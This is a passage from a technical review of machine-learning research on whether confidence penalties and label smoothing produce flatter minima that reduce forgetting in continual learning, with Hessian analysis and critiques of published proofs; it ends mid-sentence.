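The first two terms, averaged over the new task's examples, are the cross-entropy and the confidence penalty. In the third, θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value after the previous task, and Ωᵢ is its estimated importance. β sets the strength of the confidence penalty, and λ sets the strength of the third term. For EWC on ten-class tasks from CIFAR-100, the best β was 0.5. At that value, the ideal output derived in the previous section gives the labelled class a probability of about 0.68.

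The argument for adding the penalty starts with the region of weight space around each task's minimum where the loss is still acceptable. If the loss is roughly quadratic, this region is an ellipsoid whose half-width along each eigenvector of the Hessian is √(2c/h), where h is the eigenvalue and c is the acceptable rise in loss. A network can perform well on all its tasks only if their ellipsoids overlap.

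Suppose the minima for two tasks are 0.5 apart in some direction, and a rise in loss of 0.05 is acceptable. If the curvature in that direction is 10, the acceptable region around each minimum extends only 0.1, so no setting on the line between them works for both tasks. If the curvature is 0.1, each region extends 1 and they overlap widely. Cha and colleagues therefore expect wide minima to improve both stability and plasticity.

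This account of why flatness could reduce forgetting is sensible, but it applies only to the directions that separate the tasks. A penalty that reduced the largest eigenvalue would not help if later tasks moved the weights in other directions. The account also doesn't explain why a confidence penalty should widen the ellipsoids. For that, the paper relies on earlier work, including Pereyra and colleagues and *Deep Mutual Learning*. Its survey of related work even credits the optimiser based on local entropy to Pereyra and colleagues.

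### The evidence that CPR widens minima

Cha and colleagues tested the width of the minima in two ways, mainly with EWC on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. First, they added Gaussian noise to the weights after the last task and measured how much the loss rose on each task. It rose more slowly with CPR. The paper's text calls this test loss, but in the conference version, *CPR* (2021), the plot's axis is labelled "Training loss". A supplementary plot on test data shows the same pattern, as does a repeat of the experiment with another method, memory aware synapses (MAS).

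Second, they used PyHessian, a software package for studying the Hessian, to plot the loss as the weights move along the two leading eigenvectors. The valley looked wider with CPR on the training data of all ten tasks. The paper reports no eigenvalues, so the sharpness can't be compared numerically with other studies. Each plot also covers only two of the very many directions in which the weights can move.

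Label smoothing and mutual learning gave results similar to the confidence penalty's, though slightly worse. Label smoothing reduced forgetting, improved the learning of new tasks, and made the network more robust to noise in the weights. Mutual learning improved all three of the paper's performance measures, but it requires training a second network. The label smoothing result suggests that the effect doesn't depend on the direction of the KL divergence.

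### How much did it help?

The paper reports three measures. Average accuracy is the mean accuracy over all tasks after the network has learned the last one. Forgetting is the drop from a task's best earlier accuracy to its final accuracy. Intransigence is how far the network's accuracy on a task, measured just after learning it, falls below that of a network trained without any penalty. For example, if a network scores 80% on a new task and later drops to 70%, while an unpenalised network would have scored 85%, its forgetting is 0.10 and its intransigence is 0.05.

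CPR raised the average accuracy of all five methods on all four main benchmarks, but by very different amounts. The table shows some of the results, averaged over ten runs.

| Benchmark | Method | Accuracy without CPR | Accuracy with CPR | Forgetting without CPR | Forgetting with CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | EWC | 0.663 | 0.839 | 0.210 | 0.032 |
| Omniglot | SI | 0.848 | 0.862 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
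| CIFAR-100 | RWalk | 0.578 | 0.637 | 0.094 | 0.077 |
| CIFAR-100 | EWC | 0.600 | 0.633 | 0.031 | 0.029 |
| CUB200 | EWC | 0.575 | 0.610 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| CIFAR-10/100 | MAS | 0.724 | 0.726 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

Omniglot is a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with one alphabet per task, and CUB200 is a collection of bird photographs. CIFAR-10/100 starts with CIFAR-10 and continues with ten tasks from CIFAR-100. SI (synaptic intelligence) and RWalk (Riemannian walk) also estimate which weights are important.

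EWC on Omniglot had the largest gain, 17.6 percentage points, but its baseline was unusually poor. Without CPR, it forgot at least three times as much as any of the other four methods. Even with CPR, it was slightly less accurate than three of those methods without CPR. At the other extreme, MAS gained 0.2 points on CIFAR-10/100, which is too small to mean much because the paper doesn't report the spread between runs. Moving CIFAR-10 to the end of the sequence raised that gain to about 2 points, so task order also affects the gain.

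Final accuracy is the accuracy just after learning each task minus what the network later forgets, so the three measures also show where the gains came from. For EWC on CIFAR-100, 3.0 of the 3.3 points came from learning the new tasks better and about 0.2 from forgetting less. On Omniglot, almost the whole gain came from forgetting less.

Ordinary regularisation could explain the better learning of new tasks, since Pereyra and colleagues had already found that the confidence penalty improves accuracy on single tasks. Intransigence can't distinguish this explanation from one that involves several tasks, because its reference network trains without the penalty. A reference network trained with the penalty but no protection for old weights would have shown how much of the gain came from ordinary regularisation.

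Progressive neural networks provide a partial check. They freeze the parts that earlier tasks used and add new parts for each task, so they forget nothing. CPR still raised their accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 0.712 to 0.719, and the overlap of ellipsoids can't be the reason for that gain.

The paper's experiments do not rule out another cause for the large reduction in forgetting on Omniglot. EWC estimates a weight's importance from the squared gradients of the log-probabilities, and these gradients shrink as the predictions become certain. If a network is very confident on an old task, EWC may therefore do little to limit changes to the weights that task depends on. The confidence penalty keeps predictions less certain, so it could make EWC limit changes to important weights more strongly, even if the minimum is no wider.

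Cha and colleagues also chose β in a way that favoured low forgetting. Among the values that gave high accuracy on validation data, they preferred ones that reduced forgetting more than intransigence. They note that in some experiments, choosing β for accuracy alone would have led to more forgetting than without CPR. For MAS on CIFAR-100, β = 0.7 and β = 0.9 were among the most accurate settings but increased forgetting. The published forgetting figures for MAS on that benchmark are also inconsistent. Forgetting rises from 0.0416 without CPR to 0.0460 with it, but the column of differences lists a decrease of 0.0011.

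CPR's results were less consistent with methods it wasn't designed for. In a supplementary test on CIFAR-100, it raised the accuracy of five other methods by 0.2 to 3.5 points. But forgetting rose from 0.140 to 0.176 for Learning without Forgetting, a method that preserves the network's old outputs instead of its old weights. Cha and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the wide-minimum argument applies to such a method.

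### When the penalty matters

To find out which tasks benefit, Cha and colleagues applied the penalty to only one of the ten CIFAR-100 tasks, or to all except one, and averaged the results over five runs. A task trained with the penalty was usually forgotten less later, though the third task was an exception. When they left the penalty out for one task, they found no clear pattern in how much that task was forgotten.

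Applying the penalty only to the first task improved plasticity, the learning of later tasks, more than applying it to all tasks except the first. For any other task, applying it to that task alone helped less than applying it to all the others. Applying it to every task worked best. The CPR paper interprets this as evidence that a wide minimum at the start makes later learning easier. The result would also fit a simpler explanation, in which a less confident first network learns more general features that later tasks can reuse. The paper's plots of the network's internal features show more sharing between tasks with CPR, but they include no comparison of width that could separate the two explanations.

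They also tested CPR on eight Atari games learned in sequence, with three runs per method. Adding CPR raised the average reward per game by 27% for EWC, 6% for MAS and 5% for AGS-CL, a method that protects groups of weights. Reduced forgetting explained little of these gains, since the tuned baselines already avoided forgetting.

An entropy bonus also encourages exploration in reinforcement learning. The experiments used proximal policy optimisation with its built-in entropy bonus set to zero, so the baselines ran without a bonus and CPR added one. Better exploration could explain the higher rewards, even if the width of the minimum did not change.

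### Does the projection proof work?

The paper also offers a mathematical argument that the penalty reduces forgetting. It comes from information geometry, which treats probability distributions as points in a space, and it uses a relative of Pythagoras's theorem. Let C be a convex set of distributions and P a distribution outside it. The projection P* is the member of C that minimises KL(P*‖P). Then every distribution Q in C satisfies

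KL(Q‖P) ≥ KL(Q‖P*) + KL(P*‖P)

Cha and colleagues take Q to be the classifier after the old task and P to be the classifier after the new one. The set C contains all classifiers whose average divergence from the uniform distribution, KL(p‖u), is below some limit. Projecting P onto C gives a classifier P* that is at least as close to every member of C as P was, including Q, if Q is in C. They conclude that this guarantees a smaller change in loss and accuracy on the old task.

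The inequality is correct, but it doesn't describe what CPR does, partly because the two involve different inputs. The proposition compares the two classifiers on inputs from the old task, so the projection has to change the predictions for those inputs. The penalty in the loss acts only on examples from the new task. Because predictions for both tasks depend on the same weights, lowering confidence on new pictures of birds could change the predictions for old pictures of cars in any direction.

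The confidence penalty also works differently from the projection in the lemma, which starts from the new classifier and finds the nearest member of C. The penalty does not refer to an unpenalised classifier. It pulls predictions towards the uniform distribution while the cross-entropy pulls them towards the labels. The paper connects the penalty to the lemma by replacing P with the uniform distribution, but that distribution is already at the centre of C, so projecting it onto C would not change it.

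We can work out what the true projection would do. Minimising KL(P*‖P) under a limit on the average of KL(P*‖u) gives, for every input,

P*ₖ = Pₖ^(1/T) / Σⱼ Pⱼ^(1/T)

where T is a number above 1 that depends on the limit and is the same for all inputs. Since each probability Pₖ is proportional to exp(zₖ), this is temperature scaling. It keeps the predicted class the same, so it cannot change accuracy or, as the paper measures it, forgetting.

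For example, suppose the old network correctly classified a picture of a dog, with probabilities of 0.245 for cat, 0.665 for dog and 0.090 for rabbit. After learning a new task, the network produces the logits 4, 2 and 0 for the same picture, which give "cat" a probability of 0.867. Projecting with T = 2 lowers this to 0.665. The cross-entropy between the old and new predictions falls from 1.83 to 1.25, consistent with the proposition, but the network still answers "cat", so the projection hasn't reduced its forgetting of the dog.

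Training with a confidence penalty can do more than temperature scaling because it affects every weight. That may be why CPR improves accuracy in practice, but the proof doesn't cover it. The proof also doesn't involve curvature, so it couldn't support the claim about wide minima even if it described the method correctly.

### Making continual learning flatter without an output penalty

*C-Flat++* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests the other half of the argument, that flatter minima help a network that learns tasks in sequence. It cites CPR as an earlier use of wide minima, but changes the optimiser instead of adding a penalty on the outputs. The basic method, C-Flat, minimises the SAM loss plus a multiple of the largest gradient norm near the current weights. The C-Flat++ method reduces computation by making these updates only when the gradient is large, in about a quarter to a third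 of the steps.

Unlike Cha and colleagues, they report eigenvalues. The table shows their results for MEMO, a method that adds new network blocks for each task, on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. The eigenvalues and traces are from epoch 150, and the accuracies are averages over the whole sequence of tasks.

| Optimiser | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Hessian trace | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
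| Ordinary gradient descent | 21.07 | 321 | 68.49% |
| C-Flat | 6.25 | 97 | 69.48% |
| C-Flat++ | 2.64 | 86 | 69.00% |

Sharpness fell by a factor of eight, while accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1 point. The accuracies had standard deviations of 1.2 to 1.8 points, and the flattest network was not the most accurate. Across seven continual learning methods and eight settings, C-Flat raised accuracy in most cases, with average gains of 0.7 to 1.9 points per setting. The exceptions included a loss of 2.6 points for one method.

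The results on forgetting support the ellipsoid picture less. In four of seven comparisons, C-Flat seemed to forget more than ordinary training. Li and colleagues attribute this to how forgetting is measured, because a network that reaches a higher accuracy on a task can lose more. A network that falls from 90% to 75% has forgotten more than one that falls from 80% to 70%, but it is still better at the task.

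To avoid this problem, they also compared accuracy on all earlier tasks after training on the last one, with and without the optimiser that seeks flatter minima. With the optimiser, this accuracy rose from 56.6% to 59.4% for MEMO and from 36.0% to 36.9% for a replay method. For a third method, weight alignment, accuracy on the earlier tasks fell from 51.5% to 51.3%, while accuracy on the newest task rose from 56.6% to 69.4%.

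## Does lower confidence make the loss flatter in theory?

Neither of the two papers that credit entropy penalties with wide minima derives a flatter loss from less confident outputs. A short calculation mostly gives the opposite result near the end of training. The loss flattens as predictions become more confident, so a penalty that limits confidence keeps it curved. A penalty could still lead to a flatter minimum by making the logits less sensitive to the weights, but the formulas for the entropy penalty and label smoothing don't require this.

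### Two sources of curvature

For a single training example, the weights determine the logits and the logits determine the loss. By the chain rule, the slope of the cross-entropy in one weight θₐ is

∂L/∂θₐ = Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ) ∂zₖ/∂θₐ

Both factors in each product depend on the weights, so differentiating again gives two terms. In matrix form they are

Hessian = JᵀAJ + Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ) ∇²zₖ

J contains the first derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, with one row per logit, and ∇²zₖ contains the second derivatives of logit k. The first term, JᵀAJ, is the Gauss-Newton matrix, and the second is the residual term. A is the curvature of the loss in the logits:

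A = diag(p) − ppᵀ

The Hessian for one example has diagonal entries pₖ(1 − pₖ) and off-diagonal entries −pₖpₗ. For a whole training set, the Hessian is the average of these matrices over the examples.

The label q does not appear in A, so hard and smoothed labels give the same logit curvature for the same prediction. The label matters only in the residual term, which is zero when the prediction equals the target.

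As p approaches a one-hot vector, every entry of A goes to zero. For the cat picture from the first section, the largest eigenvalue of A is 0.371 with logits 2, 1 and 0. It falls to 0.212 when the logits double, and to 0.013 when they are five times their original size.

### Curvature at the best outputs

The eigenvalues of A have a simple form when the labelled class has probability p and each of the other K − 1 classes has probability r. One eigenvalue is zero, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The largest is Kpr, and its eigenvector raises the labelled logit while lowering all the others equally. The remaining K − 2 eigenvalues equal r, and their eigenvectors shift the wrong logits relative to each other.

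The table applies this to ten classes, using the best outputs derived earlier for each penalty.

| Situation | Probability of labelled class | Largest eigenvalue of A |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prediction | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| Confidence penalty, β = 1 | 0.48 | 0.277 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.091 |
| Confidence penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.00045 |
| Hard label, late in training | 0.9999 | 0.00011 |

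The logit curvature at the label smoothing optimum is about 800 times that of a network trained on hard labels until it gives the correct class a probability of 0.9999. The eigenvalue peaks at a probability of one half and is lower for a uniform prediction, so lower confidence doesn't always mean higher curvature. But a network that classifies its training set well is usually more confident than one half, and in that range lowering its confidence raises the curvature. A confidence penalty with β = 1 would bring the network almost exactly to the peak.

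### The penalised loss or the plain loss?

These figures describe the plain cross-entropy. Training minimises the penalised loss, whose curvature can be different. For the confidence penalty with two classes, let g be the gap between the labelled logit and the other, so that p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). The derivative of the output entropy with respect to g is −p(1 − p)g, which makes the slope of the penalised loss

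dL/dg = −(1 − p) + βp(1 − p)g = (1 − p)(βpg − 1)

The slope is zero at the gap found earlier, g = 1/(βp). Differentiating again at that point leaves only the derivative of the second factor:

d²L/dg² = (1 − p)(βp + βp(1 − p)g) = βp(1 − p) + (1 − p)²

The last step uses βpg = 1. The plain cross-entropy has a curvature of p(1 − p) at the same point.

| β | Best probability p | Curvature of penalised loss | Curvature of plain loss |
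|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.0000045 | 0.000045 |
| 0.5 | 0.902 | 0.054 | 0.089 |
| 1 | 0.782 | 0.218 | 0.170 |
| 2 | 0.677 | 0.542 | 0.219 |

The penalised loss is the flatter of the two at β = 0.5 but the sharper at β = 1. Reports of sharpness for networks trained with a confidence penalty therefore need to state which loss was measured. The curvature in both columns increases with β, though, and without a penalty it would keep falling towards zero.

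The label-smoothed and plain losses have the same A but different slopes. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the smoothed loss has zero slope at its optimum, while the plain loss at that point still falls as confidence rises. If the logits move a distance of 0.1 in the worst direction, the smoothed loss rises by 0.0005 and the plain loss by 0.0099, about 22 times as much. Averaging over random noise would mostly remove the effect of the slope, because uphill and downhill shifts cancel, but a worst-case test like the one in SAM would count it as sharpness.

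### The network's own derivatives

Sharpness in the weights also depends on J. Networks usually become more confident because their weights grow, and larger weights tend to make the logits more sensitive to weight changes, so J grows while A shrinks.

Granziol illustrates the competition with a toy network whose output is the product of three weights. The table shows the same network on a two-class problem with cross-entropy loss. All three weights equal w, so the logit gap is w³ and the squared length of its gradient is 3w⁴.

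| w | Probability of labelled class | Logit curvature p(1 − p) | Squared gradient of the gap | Gauss-Newton eigenvalue | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 3.0 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| 1.2 | 0.849 | 0.128 | 6.2 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 | 0.967 | 0.032 | 15.2 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 48.0 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

As confidence rises, the loss first gets sharper because J grows faster than A shrinks. It later gets flatter because A shrinks exponentially with the logit gap, while J grows only as a power of the weights. Granziol gives the same argument for deep networks of this general kind. A confidence penalty that stopped this toy network at w = 1 instead of w = 1.2 would make the loss flatter, but stopping it at w = 1.5 instead of w = 2 would make the loss 26 times sharper.

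The Hessian describes only small shifts. If a larger shift reverses the logit gap, the loss rises more for a confident network. Cross-entropy rises by about 11 when the gap goes from 11 to −11, but by about 4.5 when it goes from 4.5 to −4.5. A less confident network could therefore have higher curvature and still show a smaller rise in loss when large random noise is added to its weights. This could reconcile the theory with the noise tests in *Deep Mutual Learning* and CPR, in which the less confident networks seemed to be at wider minima.

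### What happens in the limit of long training

*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument about A into a theorem. If a network's predictions converge to the one-hot labels and the first and second derivatives of its logits stay bounded, its sharpness converges to zero. The proof treats the two parts of the Hessian separately. The largest eigenvalue of A is at most the sum of its eigenvalues, 1 − Σₖ pₖ², which goes to zero as p becomes one-hot. The residual term goes to zero because each pₖ − qₖ does.

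The condition on the derivatives is stronger than it looks, because one-hot predictions normally require unbounded weights, and J usually grows with the weights. Granziol addresses this problem informally by comparing exponential and polynomial growth.

For label smoothing, Liu and colleagues show that the sum of the eigenvalues of A converges to a positive number. They use a version that divides ε among the wrong classes only, so with ten classes and ε = 0.1 the labelled class has a target probability of 0.9. In this case the sum converges to 0.189 and the largest eigenvalue to 0.1. They conclude that the sharpness also stays above a positive constant, but this lower bound doesn't determine how sharp the minimum is.

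One step of that proof needs correcting. It multiplies the size of J by the average eigenvalue of A, but A has a zero eigenvalue for shifting all the logits equally. If changing the weights could only shift all the logits equally, the Gauss-Newton matrix would be zero whatever the labels. The conclusion holds if some change in the weights alters the differences between logits, as in any useful classifier. The proof can then use the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of A, 0.011 in this example, instead of the average.

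Liu and colleagues used these results to explain spikes in the training loss during very long runs. They traced the spikes to rounding. In the common 32-bit format, the computed loss is exactly zero once the labelled logit exceeds the others by about 16. The gradient for the labelled class then also rounds to zero, while the tiny gradients for the other classes remain and push the weights in a consistent direction. When Liu and colleagues computed the loss in 64-bit format, the spikes disappeared.

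Label smoothing also removed the rounding spikes, since it keeps the gaps far below 16, but a different kind of spike appeared instead. Liu and colleagues attribute the new spikes to the remaining curvature. Gradient descent with learning rate η on a quadratic loss of curvature λ multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ at each step, so it diverges when λ exceeds 2/η.

The new spikes are consistent with the theorem, but they don't show that the sharpness was large. The runs used Adam, an optimiser that takes larger steps when recent gradients have been small. With the runs' settings, Adam can raise the effective learning rate from 0.001 to as much as 100,000, and at that rate a curvature of 0.00002 is enough to cause instability.

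The theorem for hard labels applies only if the network can fit every label with near certainty. In language modelling, the same text can continue in several ways, so even a perfect model would remain uncertain about most words. When Liu and colleagues trained a language model with 110 million parameters, only about 4,000 of the 131,000 tokens in each step had a loss that rounded to zero. These tokens were predictable, such as "org" in a web address. For the other tokens, the logit curvature need not vanish even without a penalty.

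### A test in which only confidence can change

Granziol used weight decay, which also keeps the logits small, to test how confidence affects sharpness. The simplest test used logistic regression, a network with no hidden layers and 7,850 weights, on MNIST. This model's loss is convex, so there are no separate sharp and flat minima for training to reach.

| Weight decay | Validation accuracy | Largest eigenvalue | Mean eigenvalue |
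|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.48% | 12.26 | 0.0132 |
| 0.0001 | 94.00% | 14.17 | 0.0153 |
| 0.0005 | 94.08% | 15.84 | 0.0171 |

The split of the Hessian explains why this small experiment is so informative. In logistic regression the logits are linear in the weights, so their second derivatives are zero and the residual term vanishes. J contains only the pixel values, which weight decay cannot change. The higher sharpness must therefore come from A, meaning that the predictions changed. (The decay term adds its own curvature, but far too little to matter here.)

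The gain in accuracy is less certain than the rise in sharpness, because it amounts to 30 of the 5,000 validation images. In a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, accuracy rose more, from 94.4% to 96.7%, and sharpness also increased.

Granziol found the same pattern in larger networks on CIFAR-100. Weight decay raised the validation accuracy of a 164-layer residual network from 73.12% to 77.36%. It also raised the Frobenius norm of the Hessian (the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues) from 0.00005 to 0.003. In a wide residual network, weight decay made the largest eigenvalue almost 30 times higher and raised accuracy by more than 5 points.

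These larger networks are a weaker test of the role of confidence because they use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by a constant leaves the outputs unchanged, but halving those weights quadruples the curvature in them. Weight decay can therefore raise the sharpness of these networks without changing their predictions. The results are still evidence against using raw sharpness to predict accuracy, but they don't measure how much of the increase came from less confident outputs.

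### How random labels flatten a minimum

Damian and colleagues prove that noisy labels, which also lower confidence, lead to flatter minima. This flattening acts through J and depends on the noise, so the theorem only seems to contradict the results above.

Suppose the labels in a two-class problem flip with probability r each time an example comes up. The expected loss on an example is lowest when the logit gap is ln((1 − r)/r), which is 1.39 for r = 0.2. The logit curvature there is r(1 − r), or 0.16. Any weights that give every example its best gap are a global minimiser, so all global minimisers have this same logit curvature. The residual term of the Hessian is zero at each one, so their Hessians can differ only through J, the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the weights.

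The proof depends on the finite gap, because with hard labels there would be no minimiser to analyse. Damian and colleagues assume that the averaged loss of each example has a single finite minimum and rises at least quadratically around it. The squared, logistic and exponential losses all meet this condition when labels flip at random.

The noise can move the weights towards flatter minimisers. A simple example is a valley with two weights, x along the floor and y across it, and loss ½a(x)y². Every point on the floor has zero loss and zero slope, so gradient descent without noise stays wherever it arrives. If noise keeps y fluctuating around zero with variance v, the slope along x, ½a′(x)y², averages ½a′(x)v. The weights therefore drift towards smaller a, where the valley is wider. If a(x) = 1 + x² and v = 0.01, the average slope at x = 2 is 0.02, which pushes x towards the flattest point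 at zero.

Label noise suits this mechanism unusually well because it is stronger in steeper directions. The gradient noise from a flipped label is proportional to the derivative of the network's output, which also creates the curvature. When the learning rate is small, this keeps the fluctuations about equal in all curved directions. With most other kinds of noise, steep curvature would suppress the fluctuations and weaken the drift.

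Ordinary minibatch noise disappears at a global minimiser because every example's gradient is zero there. Label smoothing of matching strength (ε = 2r with two classes) has the same minimisers and Hessians as flipping labels at random with probability r, but it lacks the noise that would move the weights along the set of minimisers. For classification, Damian and colleagues analyse an algorithm called "SGD with Label Smoothing", though it flips labels at random and never trains on soft targets.

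The learning rate determines which eigenvalues the noise penalises most. Each eigenvalue h contributes −ln(1 − ηh/2)/(2η) to the effective penalty, up to a constant factor. For small η this is close to h/4, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the trace. With η = 0.1, an eigenvalue of 10 contributes 3.5, compared with 2.5 under the h/4 approximation, and an eigenvalue of 19 contributes 15, compared with 4.75. At high learning rates the penalty therefore acts mostly on the largest eigenvalue, as SAM does.

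The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It covers only smooth networks that start near a global minimiser, and it doesn't guarantee that training approaches the flattest one.

The effect can be large in practice. Damian and colleagues started with two ResNet18 networks that classified all their CIFAR-10 training images correctly. One had a test accuracy of 76%, and the other, which had first memorised random labels, had 48%. When training continued with labels that flipped with probability 0.2, the trace of the Hessian fell in both networks. The first network reached the accuracy of ordinary training from random weights, and the second came within 1 percentage point of it. This comparison with ordinary training doesn't show how a network trained on the averaged labels would have behaved.

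### A better-conditioned loss can be sharper

In *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024, not the group that proposed temperature scaling) prove a result that sounds more favourable to the penalties: label smoothing lowers the condition number of the Hessian. This number is the ratio of the Hessian's largest eigenvalue to its smallest nonzero one. Lowering it helps gradient descent, because the largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate and the smallest nonzero one determines how slowly the flattest curved direction converges.

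Their analysis starts from neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training. All training images in a class come to have nearly identical features (the inputs to the last layer), and the class averages end up equally far apart. In experiments on three image collections, this pattern appeared faster and more strongly with label smoothing. To study it mathematically, they treat the features as variables that training can set directly, without the earlier layers. They then examine the Hessian for the last layer's weights with the features fixed, and for the features with the weights fixed.

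In both cases the condition number is Kp, the largest eigenvalue of A, Kpr, divided by the smallest nonzero one, r. With ten classes, it falls from about 10 for a fully confident network to 9.1 at the label smoothing optimum.

| | Hard labels, p = 0.9999 | Label smoothing, p = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue of A | 0.00011 | 0.091 |
| Smallest nonzero eigenvalue of A | 0.000011 | 0.010 |
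| Condition number | 10.0 | 9.1 |

Label smoothing raises both eigenvalues by a factor of 800 to 900, which makes the loss much more sharply curved. The smaller eigenvalue rises slightly more, so the condition number falls by 9% and the loss becomes slightly rounder. Near a minimum, the number of steps plain gradient descent needs grows roughly in proportion to the condition number, so this reduction could explain only a slight speed-up.

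Smoothing also shrinks the features and the last layer's weights, which lowers the sharpness. In Guo and colleagues' model, both Hessians contain an extra factor proportional to the logit gap. The gap falls from 11.4 to 4.5 in this example, which offsets only a small part of the increase in A. By their formulas, the minimum with label smoothing is still about 320 times as sharp as the one without it.

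The same formulas connect label smoothing to Granziol's experiments. At the best solution, each wrong class has probability (s + ε)/K, where s grows with the strength of the weight decay. In this model, weight decay lowers confidence exactly as increasing the label smoothing by s would, so it also raises the logit curvature.

### Flat networks that have memorised noise

If confidence can flatten the loss by itself, a flat minimum need not be a good one. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, prove this for networks with one input number and one hidden layer of rectifier units. They place n training points at equal distances between −1 and 1 and give each one any label, +1 or −1. They then construct a network whose output is +γ at every point labelled +1 and −γ at every point labelled −1. Its sharpness is at most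 a constant times

(n²γ + 1)e^(−γ)

The two factors correspond to J and A. Neighbouring points are about 2/n apart, so an output that must swing between γ and −γ needs slopes of about nγ. Each of the roughly n bends requires a hidden unit with squared weights of about that size, so the squared gradient summed over the units is about n²γ. The logit curvature at an output of γ is less than e^(−γ).

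With 100 points, and leaving out the constant, the bound is about 340 for γ = 5, 4.5 for γ = 10 and 0.0004 for γ = 20. A network can therefore memorise completely random labels and still have a sharpness arbitrarily close to zero if it is confident enough. This cannot happen with squared loss, because the loss has constant curvature with respect to the output, so the sharpness reflects all the bends in the network's function.

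This example of a network that performs badly at a flat minimum complements the rescaling argument of Dinh and colleagues, who showed that a network can perform well at a sharp one. Rescaling the layers could not produce this example, because rescaling can make sharpness arbitrarily large but not arbitrarily small.

Qiao and Wang also prove that flatness does restrict the network if enough of its predictions are uncertain. Call a training point uncertain if the network's output there lies between −γ and γ. The logit curvature at such a point is at least Γ = e^(−γ)/(1 + e^(−γ))², so a low sharpness is possible only if J is small. In this type of network, a small J means an output with limited bending. If f is the output and the inputs lie between −M and M, with M at least 1, the bound is

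1 + 2∫ |f″(x)| h(x) dx ≤ (n / (n_γ Γ)) · (sharpness + 2M · training loss)

where n_γ is the number of uncertain points. The integral measures the total bending, with a weight h(x) that is largest in the middle of the uncertain points and falls to zero at the outermost ones.

Confidence weakens the restriction by increasing the factor in front. The factor is about 9.5 if all the points are uncertain at γ = 2, but about 22,000 if the network is so confident that γ has to be 10 to include them all. In the second case, even a very small sharpness barely restricts the shape of the function.

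They did not analyse output penalties, but the bound holds for any weights at which the loss is twice differentiable, however training reached them. With two classes and label smoothing at ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the output is ±2.94. If the network fits every smoothed label, all its training points are uncertain at γ = 2.94 and the factor is 21. If a network bent sharply to match noisy labels at this level of confidence, its loss would therefore have to be sharp too. This suggests that the penalties have a more modest role than the wide-minimum argument gives them. They don't flatten the loss, but they can prevent high confidence from making it look flat when the network has memorised its labels.

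Such a restriction matters only if something keeps the sharpness low. The learning rate might, since gradient descent with learning rate η is unstable where the sharpness exceeds 2/η. A network trained on hard labels can stay within this limit by becoming more confident, but with label smoothing it would have to reduce J instead, which in the setting of Qiao and Wang means learning a function that bends less.

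Their guarantee for new data needs further assumptions. The network must approach the best possible test loss as the amount of data grows, even if very slowly, and it must fit the training data in the region of interest at least as well as the true function does. Flatness then improves the rate within the region where the true probabilities are uncertain. The excess loss there shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5), apart from logarithmic factors, so ten times as much data cuts the bound by a factor of about 2.5. No method can guarantee a faster rate in general for functions with limited total bending.

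The proofs cover only one-dimensional inputs, two-layer networks and the logistic loss, and they do not show that gradient descent reaches the required kind of solution. In simulations with noisy labels and a fixed learning rate, gradient descent did not end at the flat, memorising solutions, especially when there were many training points. Learning rates of 0.8 to 1 also gave smoother functions than 0.01.

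## Does measured sharpness fall when the penalties are used?

Early in training, sharpness grows less with strong label smoothing than without it, but by the end of a long run the smoothed network can be sharper. MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey (2023) observed both effects in *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation*, the most direct test of label smoothing so far. No comparable measurements seem to exist for the confidence penalty.

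### Sharpness during a training run

The sharpness of a deep network usually rises as it trains, which researchers call progressive sharpening. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that when gradient descent uses the full training set, sharpness stops rising at about 2/η, the stability limit from the previous section, where η is the learning rate. It then hovers around that value while the loss keeps falling unevenly. They called this regime the edge of stability.

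MacDonald and colleagues trained VGG11, a convolutional network with 11 layers of weights, using all of CIFAR-10 at each step. They set the smoothing parameter ε to 0, 0.5 and 0.75 and ran each setting five times. The networks with hard labels (ε = 0) trained until they reached 99% accuracy, and the smoothed ones trained for the same number of steps. Sharpness rose less with more smoothing at all three learning rates tested, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02, which put the edge of stability at 25, 50 and 100. The same was true of ResNet18, a residual network.

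They then trained VGG11 with ordinary batches of 128 images. During the first epoch (one pass through the training data), smoothing again reduced the growth in sharpness. Over 90 epochs, though, sharpness fell to zero with hard labels but levelled off above zero with smoothed labels. The logits of the hard-label network had kept growing, and the curvature of cross-entropy vanishes as predictions approach certainty, as derived in the previous section. The measured effect of label smoothing on sharpness therefore reversed between the first epoch and the 90th.

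The full-batch runs also used far more smoothing than usual. With ten classes, ε = 0.5 lowers the target for the labelled class to 0.55, and ε = 0.75 lowers it to 0.325. The usual ε = 0.1 lowers it only to 0.91, so it could have a much smaller effect on early sharpening.

### Why closer targets slow the sharpening

MacDonald and colleagues explain the early effect through the input-output Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. The Jacobian's norm is the largest change in the output per unit change in the input.

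Suppose two training images with different labels are a distance of 10 apart. Their one-hot targets are √2, or about 1.41, apart. To fit both, the network's output has to change by 1.41 over a distance of 10, so its slope must be at least 0.141 somewhere between the images. Label smoothing multiplies the distance between the targets by 1 − ε, which lowers the required slope to 0.127 for ε = 0.1, 0.071 for ε = 0.5 and 0.035 for ε = 0.75.

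Their theorem turns this into a lower bound on the Jacobian at the training points. If every output is within ℓ of its target, then with high probability

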